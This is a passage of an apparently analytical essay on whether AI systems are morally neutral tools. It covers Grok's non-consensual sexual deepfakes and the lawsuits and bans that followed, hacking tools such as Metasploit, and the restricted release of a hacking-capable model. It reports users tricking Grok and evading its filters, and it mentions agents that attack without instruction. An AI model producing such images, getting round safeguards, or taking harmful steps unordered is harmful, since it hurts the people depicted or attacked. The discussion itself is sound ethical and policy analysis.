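| What fixes the look of the picture | The user's hand | Mostly the user's editing | The software, working from a short request |
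| Can it decline a job? | No | Rarely | Yes |
| Who publishes the result? | The user, if anyone | The user, if anyone | Grok's own account, automatically |
| Can the provider see what people make? | No | Generally not | Yes |
| Can the provider change it after release? | No | Through updates | Yes, for everybody at once |

Grok generates the picture itself, and xAI's decisions affect which pictures it will generate. Salvaggio describes several points at which a developer can intervene. The developer can remove pornography from the training data, as OpenAI did for its image generator DALL-E. It can write standing instructions that the model receives with every request. Grok's instructions included one that loosened how it should interpret words suggesting youth. The developer can also rewrite a user's request before the model acts on it, or check the finished picture before anyone sees it.

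The last of these is the most damaging for xAI, because Grok already labelled some pictures as unsuitable for work and made users click to see them. Software that can label a picture can also be used to block it, though it makes mistakes. xAI had therefore built part of the safeguard its critics were demanding, but used it to cover pictures that it still published.

Adobe has long blocked Photoshop from processing images of many banknotes, so it has at least once decided that a misuse was worth preventing. But it would find it much harder to block fake nudes made by hand. Grok users state what they want in a sentence, while someone using Photoshop's ordinary editing tools cuts, pastes and blends in hundreds of small steps, most of which look the same whether the result is a holiday card or an abusive composite.

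xAI itself relies on Grok's ability to refuse. Musk said in January that Grok turned down illegal requests, and blamed any exceptions on users who had tricked it. That is a reasonable thing to say about a product with safeguards, but it is incompatible with the comparison to a pen. Nobody would say in a pen's defence that it usually declines to write libels.

Publication separates Grok from Photoshop even more clearly. Someone who makes a composite at home still has to decide whether to show it to anybody, and may lose their nerve. On X, users requested and published the picture in a single act. DiResta and Szóka (2026) point out in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that users could have the picture appear in the replies to the woman they wanted to harass, and that she would be notified each time. Story and Jenkins draw their main moral distinction between keeping a false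 picture private and distributing it, and every user who made one in public had distributed it.

Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, who founded the website MuslimGirl, alleges in a lawsuit that several accounts asked Grok for sexual images underneath a photograph she had posted, and that it replied with pictures of her in lingerie and without her hijab. Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that she also claims that when she complained, X hid the images from her but left them visible to everyone else. These claims have not yet been tested in court.

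If her account is accurate, each user could see what earlier users had done to the same photograph and chose to add to it, unlike the hobbyists who each publish one AI novel without knowing about the others. That makes it harder for any of the users to argue that one picture made little difference.

Finally, a company that sells a pen never sees it again. xAI ran Grok on its own computers and posted the results on its own network, and within two weeks of the surge it had twice changed what Grok would do. Most people would object on privacy grounds if Adobe inspected the files on their computers, but xAI could find these pictures without spying on anyone because it had published them itself.

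The comparison with Photoshop works for judging a user who posts a single picture, because an equally convincing fake wrongs the woman about as much whichever tool made it. It doesn't extend to the provider, because xAI supplied the finished picture and the audience, and could have withheld both.

### What ease of use changes

Making a convincing composite used to take practice and several hours. Grok's users needed only a one-sentence prompt and no skill, and until 8 January they could do it for free. This difference seems important, but it is not obvious what it changes morally.

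The tool's speed hardly changes how wrong a single act is, because the person shown has as much reason to object to a picture made in ten seconds as to the same picture made over an evening.

What ease changes is how many people do it. Imagine a thousand people who would each like to have such a picture of somebody they know:

| Effort needed | People willing to make it |
|---|---|
| An evening with editing software | 20 |
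| Ten minutes finding and paying for a specialised website | 100 |
| One sentence, free of charge | 600 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how a tool can multiply abuse thirtyfold without making any single act worse. If the provider of the one-sentence tool blocks these requests, 100 people will go to the website instead, and the other 500 will give up. The objection that people who want such pictures will always find a way to get them is therefore true only of the most determined, who would be a minority here.

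Some evidence suggests that the real figures follow this pattern, though none of it isolates the effect of ease. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and about fourteen times as many in the nine days after it. But the editing feature was already available on 29 December, so publicity from the network's owner and users copying one another must explain part of the rise. Conger and colleagues also mention Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake images of real people, which held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Grok passed that number within hours, but a video takes more work than a still picture, and the forum was less prominent than X. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said that earlier tools never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". These figures don't show how much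 each contributed.

DiResta and Szóka say that researchers had long expected people to make images like these with AI, but thought they would use freely available models and share the images in underground or encrypted chats. Abusers would then have had to seek out those models and chats, which many of Grok's users probably never would have done.

Ease is therefore a poor excuse for the user, even if the picture took only a sentence and everybody was doing it. Refraining took no effort, and the woman in the photograph had the same claim on the user as if the picture had taken all night. Ease may still affect how much blame the user deserves, because effort is evidence about the person. A man who spends six hours on a fake nude has had time to reconsider, so his persistence suggests real malice or obsession, whereas someone who spends ten seconds may only have been thoughtless. As with planned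 and impulsive killings, the difference disappears if the quick user had been planning the humiliation for a week.

This means many people who never made a fake nude before 2025 deserve less credit for that than they might think. In the invented example, 580 people would make one if it took a single typed sentence but not if it took an evening. While it took an evening, they behaved no worse than people who would have refused however easy it was, but it was the effort that stopped them rather than their conscience.

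For xAI, the increase itself is the issue, because xAI, unlike its users, decides how easy the tool is to use. It would be unreasonable to hold a company responsible for every bad consequence of making something easier, since the same feature also makes it easy to restore a family photograph or remove a stranger from the background. The narrower case against xAI is that it could foresee the abuse, because websites for undressing people in photographs already existed, and could make the abuse harder without making the other edits harder.

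xAI could object to the second point that software can't see consent. DiResta and Szóka note that images of child abuse are always illegal and that a company can generally recognise them by looking, whereas a sexual picture of an adult may be perfectly welcome to the person it shows. Any block would therefore stop some harmless requests, like Musk's. That is a real cost, but it is a small one. People who want a picture of themselves in a bikini have other ways to get it, and a provider that cannot check consent has no good reason to presume it when a stranger has supplied the photograph.

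Musk also said that demands to restrict Grok were an attempt to suppress free speech. Blocking undressed images would only stop xAI from making them for users, who could still say whatever they liked about a woman and argue for their right to undress her in images.

### Charging for the feature

On 8 January X restricted image generation by Grok's account to users who paid for premium features. Conger and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the number of images. The drop fits the idea that small obstacles deter many people, but paying also requires a card and usually a name, so some users may have stopped because they would no longer be anonymous.

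The restriction did not protect a woman whose harasser was a subscriber. DiResta and Szóka compare it unfavourably with Google's response when its Gemini model generated images of Black and Asian Nazis. Google switched off the feature until it had fixed the problem, even though the images were clearly legal, whereas X began to charge for its feature. If X restricted the feature because the images were wrong, it was strange to sell them to fewer people.

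About a week later X announced that Grok's account would no longer put real people in bikinis or other revealing clothing. The account then mostly ignored requests for bikinis, but still produced images of people in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. Even this partial fix showed that xAI could have prevented a large part of the abuse from the start.

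### Regulators and courts

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain, France, Ireland, California and the European Union opened investigations. The EU's investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle called it a test of whether regulators could enforce the Digital Services Act at all. That law requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had published three annual risk reports, none of which assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item".

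Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or so closely connected to it that X had to include it. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. If that is right, xAI can hardly say that it did what it could but determined users defeated it.

American law was written with older tools in mind. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, and requires platforms to remove them on request. It suits cases where someone makes an image in Photoshop and uploads it. DiResta and Szóka point out that it does not require AI providers to stop making new images from the same photograph, and that victims can use it only after the harm is done.

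The pen comparison has legal consequences too. Section 230, an American law, largely protects platforms from liability for what other people post. If Grok were a pen, the user would be the only author of each picture and X could claim that protection. DiResta and Szóka think X cannot, because Section 230 does not protect a company that helps develop the content, even in part. Salvaggio describes the question as unsettled.

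Courts may settle the question in suits that people shown in the pictures have brought against xAI. In California, a group of women has proposed a class action over sexual deepfakes of them. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. A judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Neither ruling resolves the women's claims. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI used abusive images made by Grok to train it further. If that were proved, xAI would be even less like a pen maker, because it would have used the abusive images to develop its own product.

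On 14 July 2026 xAI sued one of its users, a South Carolina man whom police had arrested in February on charges of sexually exploiting a minor. Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports that the images in the case showed both adults and children. According to Deepfake Watch's summary of the complaint, the man opened accounts under false names and kept trying after Grok's safeguards had repeatedly blocked his requests. xAI says that in 2026 it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the American clearing house for missing and exploited children, leading to at least 244 arrests.

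If the allegations are true, this man deserves severe blame, and a company that had taken every reasonable precaution would deserve little or none for what he did. But he had to deceive xAI and get around its filters, whereas in most of the January cases users on X asked openly and Grok complied. A victory over him would show that some people abuse a guarded system, but not whether xAI had guarded it well enough.

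The victims' lawyers say it had not. In an amended complaint filed a week earlier, one plaintiff alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make thousands of abusive images from a single photograph of her as a child. She says xAI sent the authorities one report, which contained only the original, innocent photograph. Both lawsuits could succeed, because a court can find that a user did something terrible with Grok and also that xAI made it too easy.

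Minnesota has gone further with a ban, effective 1 August 2026, on services that let people make such images. Companies that offer them face fines of $500,000, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026). xAI challenged the law with the Justice Department's support, but a federal judge declined to block it on 4 September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

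### The European ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a more detailed rule, a ban that has applied since 2 December 2026. The changes to the EU's AI Act that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 did not include the ban. The Council, which represents national governments, and the European Parliament each added a version in March 2026, after the Grok episode, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

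The ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. Each ban prohibits three things, and each prohibition is a different answer to the tool-neutrality argument.

Under the regulation, the provider of an undressing app can't excuse itself by saying that users choose whose photograph to upload, because the provider has already decided what will happen to the photograph. Unlike a crowbar, the app has only one function, so its maker can't claim that only the user had a bad purpose.

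This part of the ban forbids supplying a system under conditions in which people will use it to make such images of those who have not agreed. It does not assume that the technology is evil in itself. Under the regulation's preamble, developers may still build the technical capability to generate the images, but the supplier of a system intended for that purpose should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A follower of Joseph Pitt, who thinks that artefacts contain no values, could accept all of this.

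The rule against supplying a system without reasonable safeguards is aimed at general-purpose products like Grok. It applies when a system's design makes the prohibited images a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent them and to correct misuse. A provider may therefore break the law without wanting anyone to make such images.

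Here the law relies on the features that distinguish Grok from a pen. No pen reliably produces a convincing nude of a named person, whoever is holding it. A pen maker also has no filter to install and no reports of misuse to act on. What counts as reasonable depends on the system. According to the preamble, a provider that keeps control of its system, for example by running it through a website, may be able to do more. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download can do less afterwards. A provider does not automatically breach the law when a user defeats a good safeguard. xAI could use its account of the South Carolina case as a defence under this part, but it would have to show that its safeguards were adequate.

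**Using a system to make the images.** The law also prohibits a "deployer" from using any AI system for this purpose, whether the system was designed for it, lacked safeguards or had safeguards that the deployer evaded. This matches the view of Grok's defenders that whether a user does wrong depends on their purpose, whichever AI tool they pick. Someone who uses a badly guarded system for ordinary work, or who gets such an image by accident, does not break this rule.

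The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. That probably excludes most of the people who sent requests to Grok, so in practice the new ban mostly concerns companies. Dealing with personal users is left to national criminal law, and the regulation expressly leaves open prosecution under other laws.

A convincing composite made by hand in Photoshop also falls outside the ban, because no AI system made it. The person shown has just as much reason to object, but lawmakers can have good reason to treat two tools differently even when the acts done with them are equally wrong. According to the preamble, these AI systems "enable abuse at scale"; hand editing does so to a much smaller extent. A rule against the AI system prevents far more abuse and burdens legitimate users less than a rule requiring Adobe to inspect every edit would.

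The ban does not cover all the kinds of images in the January scandal. The preamble excludes realistic pictures of partly undressed people that neither reveal intimate parts nor show explicit activity. The rule would therefore allow many of the bikini images of adults, even if the woman had objected and hundreds of strangers had seen them. It might also allow a picture that removed a Muslim woman's hijab, which Al-Khatahtbeh regards as an attack on her religious identity. A definition based on body parts is easier to program into a filter and to apply in court, but it misses humiliations that depend on who the person is.

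The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* puts the maximum fine for breaking the ban at €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. But the day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports a complaint by 81 members of the European Parliament that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework for enforcing the ban.

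One day is too short to judge a law, but the difficulty will not go away soon. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, 46 of them women. They say most of the harm comes from small sites, often outside Europe, which a fine based on turnover may not deter. They want search engines to remove seized sites from their results, and payment companies, app stores and hosting firms to share responsibility for keeping these businesses out. Someone determined enough would still get through, but the extra trouble might stop someone acting on impulse.

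## Hacking tools from Metasploit to Claude Mythos

Most hacking tools can be used for security testing as well as crime, unlike an app that undresses people in photographs, which has only one use. Companies pay testers to break into their computer systems and report the weaknesses before criminals find them, and the testers need much the same software as the criminals. The best-known example is Metasploit, a free program that H. D. Moore created in 2003. It contains a library of exploits, pieces of code that take advantage of flaws in other software. Route Fifty's *How zero-day exploits can improve security* explains that the user picks a target machine, the flaws to test for, and what should happen if one of them lets the program in.

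A hired tester and an intruder can therefore type exactly the same commands into the same tool, yet one is doing a job and the other is committing a crime. In most disputes about tools, by contrast, the tool changes while the act seems to stay the same. Many people would say the difference between the tester and the intruder is intent.

### Moore's defence of publishing exploits

Moore said that Metasploit began as "more of a political thing than anything else". In 2003, attackers already had exploits that defenders mostly lacked, and Moore wanted to put them on the same footing. Greenemeier (2006), in *Q&A*, asked what good it did to publish an exploit. Moore answered that without one, testers cannot do their jobs, companies cannot write reliable intrusion detectors, and network administrators cannot check that a patch (an update that fixes a flaw) has worked. Metasploit's developers later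 did this kind of check themselves, when attackers were exploiting a Java flaw that potentially affected billions of devices. They wrote their own exploit and used it to confirm that Oracle's patch stopped it.

Moore also denied that publication helped attackers much. "The bad guys don't use Metasploit," he told Route Fifty, adding that almost all of its exploits had appeared in real attacks first. The second claim could be true even if the first is false, because an exploit already known to the group that invented it may be new to thousands of people who could never have written it. Metasploit was also getting easier to use. Moore told Greenemeier that the developers had at first wanted only people who knew what they were doing to use it, but were "starting to give in" and add a graphical interface.

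### The reply that intruders use public tools

Richard Bejtlich, a former chief security officer at the breach-investigation company Mandiant, argues in *Security community tools help intruders* that most intruders now rely on publicly released tools. He says defenders had tried for a decade to make intrusions more expensive, and developing tools used to be one of an intruder's main expenses. Testers and researchers now pay for that work and give away the results. A technique that only a few elite groups used, on a few targets, becomes available to every petty criminal. Investigators also lose a clue, because they can learn little about an intruder from a tool that anyone can download.

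Bejtlich accepts much of the case for publishing. He agrees that defenders learn from these tools, and that "offensive" tools are hard to separate from "defensive" ones. He doubts that anyone could persuade researchers to keep their work private, and asks only that they publish advice on detecting a new tool when they release it.

Andrew Thompson, also of Mandiant, went further in 2019. He accepted that hacking tools can serve security, but wrote that there was "no viable justification" for releasing them to everybody on the internet. *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"*, a 2019 reply on a security blog, argues that restrictions mostly fail. The maker of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testers, vetted its buyers, but most Cobalt Strike servers on the open internet were running pirated copies. Even the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency,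 lost control of its tools when a group called the Shadow Brokers stole and published them. The reply adds that popular tools are easy to detect, and that restricting them handicaps the organisations with the weakest defences.

The NSA example supports both sides. According to the reply, the leak led to flaws being fixed, which let careful organisations protect themselves against attacks like WannaCry, a 2017 ransomware outbreak. But WannaCry spread by using one of the leaked exploits, and it harmed people who hadn't acted on the warning that the leak gave everyone.

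The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks the crux is whether people can learn from a published tool and so become safer. He compares the dispute to one over gun control, where the effect of adding more guns depends on the place. He cites a 2018 study by the research firm Gartner in which 35% of organisations had no security staff, though all of them had a chief information officer. Nobody at such an organisation will download Metasploit to test the network, but an intruder might use it to break in. Miessler favours more tools wherever people can learn from them, and would consider controls only where they can't.

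### Which attackers use which tools

Litvak (2020) remarked in *Advanced Pasta Threat* that after years of argument there was very little evidence for either side. He wrote a program that searched malware for code from dozens of public libraries, and found many previously unknown cases of attackers reusing that code.

Recorded Future, a company that sells information about cyber threats, scans the internet for the servers from which people direct computers they have broken into. Its *Adversary Infrastructure Report 2020* (2021) reports that more than 40% of its detections were open-source tools, and that nearly all the offensive security tools it found had links to sophisticated spying groups or high-end financial criminals. In its *2025 Year in Review* (2026), Cobalt Strike accounted for about half of the servers running offensive security tools, followed by Metasploit with more than 10%.

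Attackers do use Metasploit, even if they didn't when Moore denied it. But these figures cannot show how many of its users are attackers, because a scan can identify the software on a server but not whether its operator has a contract to do testing. Recorded Future thought that many of the servers it found at large American cloud companies probably belonged to authorised testers.

Mandiant's figures avoid this problem because they come from breaches it was called in to investigate. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike's main component appeared in 28% of investigations in 2021 but only 2% in 2025. This may be because defenders learned to spot a popular tool, as the blog reply predicted, or because intruders who want to stay hidden increasingly use legitimate software already on the victim's machines.

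Other figures from Mandiant give Moore's second claim some support. In 2018, attackers took an average of 63 days to exploit a flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2025 they started about seven days before a patch was available, so the first attackers were evidently not waiting for anyone to publish a tool, though later attackers may have been. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the July 2025 patches, and three more did so afterwards, but Mandiant does not say where the later groups got their exploits. None of these figures shows how many attacks would never have happened without public tools, which is what Bejtlich and Moore disagree about.

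### Permission and purpose

Whether or not it is right to publish hacking tools, we also have to judge the people who use them. We can see whether intent or authorisation separates a security test from a break-in by imagining four people who use Metasploit in the same way on a hospital's network.

| | Wants to help the hospital | Has a bad motive |
|---|---|---|
| Has the hospital's permission | Ana tests the network and reports its weaknesses | Ben does the same test and writes the same honest report, hoping it will get a manager he hates fired |
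| Has no permission | Cara breaks in, takes nothing and emails the hospital a list of its weaknesses | Dev breaks in to steal patients' records |

Intent doesn't make the difference here. If it did, Ben's test would be wrong and Cara's break-in would be fine. The hospital might think less of Ben, but it has no complaint about what he did to its network, because he ran exactly the test it asked for.

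The hospital does have a complaint against Cara. She might have crashed something that patients depended on. Its staff will have to spend days checking her story, since a thief could have sent the same email. Even if she did no damage, she made a decision that belonged to the hospital, like the stranger in Kirkpatrick's example who walks through an empty house.

Cara can reply that intrusions like hers do some good. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* says that ethical hackers disprove companies' false claims to be secure. That is a reason to be lenient, and sometimes an intrusion may even be justified, for example if criminals are about to shut down the intensive care unit and nobody can reach the hospital's managers. But in that case the emergency justifies the intrusion, not Cara's kindness, so Dev could also permissibly close the hole, even if he did it only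 to spite a rival gang.

Authorisation therefore explains whether the intrusion is permissible better than intent does, while intent has more effect on blame. Cara deserves much less blame than Dev, and Ben deserves some criticism although he did only what he was allowed to do. The two factors are not completely independent, because people usually give permission for a purpose. If Ben secretly keeps his findings to sell them, he is no longer doing what the hospital authorised.

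Blame also depends on what people believe they are allowed to do. Suppose a tester makes a typing error and tests the clinic next door, which did not agree to it. The tester owes the clinic an apology and probably some help, but deserves little blame if the mistake was easy to make. British law makes a similar distinction. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access is a crime only if the person knows it is unauthorised. The section does not require a bad motive, so Cara would be guilty of the same basic offence as Dev.

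### Whether intent can make an act impermissible

Some philosophers think that intent affects whether an act is permissible. Under their best-known principle, the doctrine of double effect, someone may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One bombs a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other aims to kill civilians to break the enemy's morale. Many judge that only the first may drop the bombs, even if the same number of people die.

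The doctrine applies more naturally to people who publish hacking tools than to people who use them, because publishers foresee harm that they mostly don't want. Suppose two researchers release the same exploit, both hoping that companies will fix the flaw. The first expects companies to test themselves with it, and regrets that some criminals will use it too. The second *wants* criminals to use it, because a wave of attacks would frighten companies into acting. According to the doctrine, the second researcher may be acting wrongly even if the first is not. The second plan is not entirely far-fetched. Miessler once speculated, though he said he didn't believe it, that ransomware attacks on American cities were a government exercise to toughen the cities up.

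The doctrine excuses the first researcher's unintended harm only if the good outweighs it and, on plausible versions, only if the researcher also tries to keep the harm small. Moore usually waited for a patch before releasing an exploit, though he made exceptions for slow companies. Publishing advice on detection, as Bejtlich asks, would also help.

In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson objects to the doctrine with a story about a pilot. The pilot has orders to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and asks whether this is permissible. Thomson finds it absurd to answer that it depends on what the pilot intends. The pilot needs to know about the factory, the children and the war, and can't learn about them by introspection.

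Advice to researchers tends to resemble the advice Thomson thinks the pilot needs. In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Adam Caudill suggests asking whether a patch exists, whether users have had time to install it, and whether an attacker of average skill could carry out the attack without the tool. He says a utilitarian judges a release by its consequences and treats the researcher's motives as irrelevant. Caudill once published the mistakes in a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files, knowing that its author could read the article and fix the mistakes. He knows why he did it but is still not sure whether it was ethical.

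T. M. Scanlon explains why intent seems to matter when, in his view, it usually doesn't. *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) describes his explanation, which is that people confuse whether someone may do something with whether they decided to do it in the right way. The reasons a person acts on give the act what Scanlon calls its *meaning*, or its significance for that person and others. An act's meaning can vary while its permissibility stays the same. Allan Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts*, gives the example of a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture purely for the publicity. Sparing the man is permissible and even required, but it does the tyrant no credit. Similarly, Ben is permitted to test the hospital, though the test means something unpleasant to the manager.

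Scanlon allows intent to affect permissibility indirectly. Knowing someone's intent can help predict what they will do next, so a hospital that learned about Ben's grudge would have reason to watch him. Intent can also matter when people rely on a false impression of someone's reasons. If Ben pretended to wish the manager well to get the job, he wronged the hospital by misleading it.

Critics also say that the doctrine gives the wrong answer in some cases. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon discusses a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless somebody switches it to another track, where it will kill one. Most people think switching it is permissible. In Thomson's variation, the second track loops back towards the five, so they survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. Switching it still seems permissible to Scanlon, even though the plan now depends on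 hitting that person.

FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, says that Thomson and others misunderstand the doctrine of double effect when they complain that it makes permissibility depend on a particular person's character. His version relies on the distinction between a type of act and a single instance of it. One can ask whether bombing a factory to stop weapons production is justified in these circumstances without asking what a particular pilot secretly wants. Defenders of the doctrine can also challenge critics to explain why terror bombing is wrong when a raid on a factory that kills as many civilians may not be.

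Lillehammer has a different objection to Scanlon. Suppose someone tells your friends an embarrassing truth about you purely to humiliate you. The aim seems to make this wrong, and Lillehammer thinks anyone who understands what is happening needs no deeper explanation. Scanlon could say that the real wrong is taking advantage of your vulnerability. Scanlon also argues that permissibility concerns only what people can choose, and that they can't choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer replies that someone who finds two aims equally reasonable can surely choose between them.

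The humiliation example is convincing, but it does not carry over to most hacking. Deliberate humiliation requires the aim of humiliating someone, whereas people break into computers for many reasons. If Ben read out the manager's mistakes in front of her staff to shame her, reading them out would be wrong, but the test would not. Scanlon's view also fits the two researchers better. A clinic that loses its files has the same complaint against both of them if their releases did equal damage. The one who hoped for attacks is a worse person, and we should worry more about what that researcher publishes next.

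### What a provider can know

Someone who publishes Metasploit for anyone to download learns nothing about what each user wants. The seller of Cobalt Strike could check its customers' identities but not their motives, and couldn't check people with pirated copies at all. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can learn more because it can read the requests. But Ana and Dev might send the same request, and if the model helps only people who say they have permission, Dev will claim to have it too.

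Guessing intent from requests also produces many false alarms when most users are honest. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a provider receives 10,000 requests for help with security testing, 1% of them from intruders, and that its filter flags 90% of the intruders' requests and 5% of the others. The filter will flag 90 requests from intruders and 495 from honest testers, so about 85% of the flagged requests will be innocent. A flag may therefore justify asking for more information, but not making an accusation.

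Authorisation is easier to check than intent. A hospital can sign a contract, confirm that it hired Ana and prove that it owns the network she wants to test, but no document can prove that she means well. A provider that wants to tell testers from intruders should ask for evidence of permission before guessing at motives. Such a check would not stop Ben from selling what he finds, and a careful provider would still look for signs of misuse, such as one account asking for help against dozens of unrelated companies.

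### Laws on supplying hacking tools

*Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* describes Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty that requires countries to criminalise the production and supply of certain hacking tools. Britain's equivalent is section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act. The two provisions differ in what they require of the tool and of the supplier. Where intent matters, courts often infer it from what people did.

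| Rule | What the tool must be | What the supplier must have in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, on programs | Designed or adapted primarily for committing computer crimes | Intends that someone will use it for such a crime |
| Section 3A, first offence | Any article, including a program or data | Intends that someone will use it for such a crime |
| Section 3A, second offence | Any article, including a program or data | Believes that such use is likely |

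Article 6 protects Moore on two separate grounds. He designed Metasploit for testing, and he did not intend anyone to commit crimes with it. The treaty also expressly excludes tools made for the authorised testing or protection of computer systems.

Section 3A does not require the tool to have any particular purpose, so a supplier could commit the first offence by giving a friend an ordinary tool for breaking into somebody's network. Supporters of the value-neutrality thesis should like this approach, since liability depends only on what people want to do with the tool, whatever the tool is.

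The second offence goes further, because it covers suppliers who would much prefer that nobody misused the tool. The word "likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose that 1,000 people download a program, and that each has a 1% chance of using it for a crime. No particular copy is likely to be misused, but it is almost certain that at least one will be. If "likely" refers to each copy, the publisher is safe; if it refers to the program as a whole, publishing nearly any useful security tool would be a crime. The narrower reading is more sensible, and *Why Offensive Security Needs Engineering* reported no known prosecution of a security researcher under such laws when it appeared. Even so, this ambiguity may make a researcher hesitate to publish a useful tool.

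Unlike the EU's ban on undressing apps, none of these rules depends on whether the supplier took reasonable precautions. This omission made more sense when suppliers had no control over a program after handing it over.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in its hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing to help them secure their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

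This is close to what Thompson wanted in 2019, and the objections to it are similar. Restriction is more likely to work for a hosted model than it was for Cobalt Strike, because Anthropic can cut off a customer who misuses its model, whereas a pirated copy of Cobalt Strike will run on anybody's computer. People can still steal or resell access, however. The arrangement also largely avoids the problem of intent, because an organisation that tests its own software is authorised to do so whatever its employees intend.

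The objection that restriction hurts the weakest is harder to assess. Small hospitals and town councils were never likely to get early access. But they mostly use software that larger organisations write, and they benefit when those organisations fix it, as long as somebody installs the updates. An organisation with no security staff gains more from automatic security updates than from access to a powerful hacking model.

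On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. This is a reasonable response to the false alarms in the example above, because an honest tester flagged by mistake still gets some help, while an intruder gets less than the full model could give.

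By June, Anthropic had added safeguards and the selected organisations had had two months to start making fixes, so a model too dangerous for the public in April was not necessarily too dangerous in June. Someone who thinks tools are neutral might still call the change inconsistent. Two months may not have been enough, given Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead. An article in Lawfare argues that freely available models had by then become good enough at hacking tasks to undermine the restriction, a version of the reply that others would supply the tool anyway.

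### Attacks that are not new

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. The rise was still a change from 2025, when Mandiant found that AI was not directly responsible for most successful breaches, as Help Net Security reported.

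Someone who thinks tools are morally neutral could cite "not novel" as support, much as Moore took comfort that his exploits had already appeared in real attacks. That is largely right for judging individual attackers, because an easier tool doesn't excuse a thief, just as it didn't excuse Grok's users. Agents that attack without being told to are a different problem. The finding also helps security teams, who can rely on precautions they already know about.

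But the agency was saying that the *techniques* were familiar, and "faster, cheaper and more persistent" describes differences in ease of use and scale. A lower cost alone can change who gets attacked. Suppose that an intruder expects to make £500 on average by attacking a dental practice. If an attack takes £2,000 worth of skilled labour, the cost protects the practice. If an AI agent can carry out the same attack for £20, the intruder makes £480, and every dental practice in the country loses that protection even though the technique hasn't changed.

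Bejtlich worried about the same harm when researchers began giving away their tools. As with Grok and Photoshop, this harm gives regulators a reason to treat the new tool differently, even if a court should sentence two thieves alike. The dentists would also benefit from cheaper tools, since they might pay for an automatic test that costs £20, but they would still need someone to fix whatever it found.

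## Machines that choose how a task is done

AI agents are systems that carry out a task in many steps and choose most of those steps themselves. Someone who asks an agent to research medical spending has not told it which websites to visit, or what to do if one of them keeps its data private. People who compare an AI system to a pen or a crowbar usually assume that a tool decides nothing. This is true of a crowbar, because its user alone chooses which door to open, but it is a less safe assumption for agents.

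People can delegate more or less of a task. A thermostat controls only when the boiler comes on, a taxi driver chooses the whole route, and Midjourney determined most of the details of Jason Allen's picture. A machine doesn't have to be conscious to choose how a task is done. The user's instructions only have to leave several options open, so that something in the machine determines which one it takes. If some of those options are morally wrong, the user may benefit from a wrongful act they didn't order.

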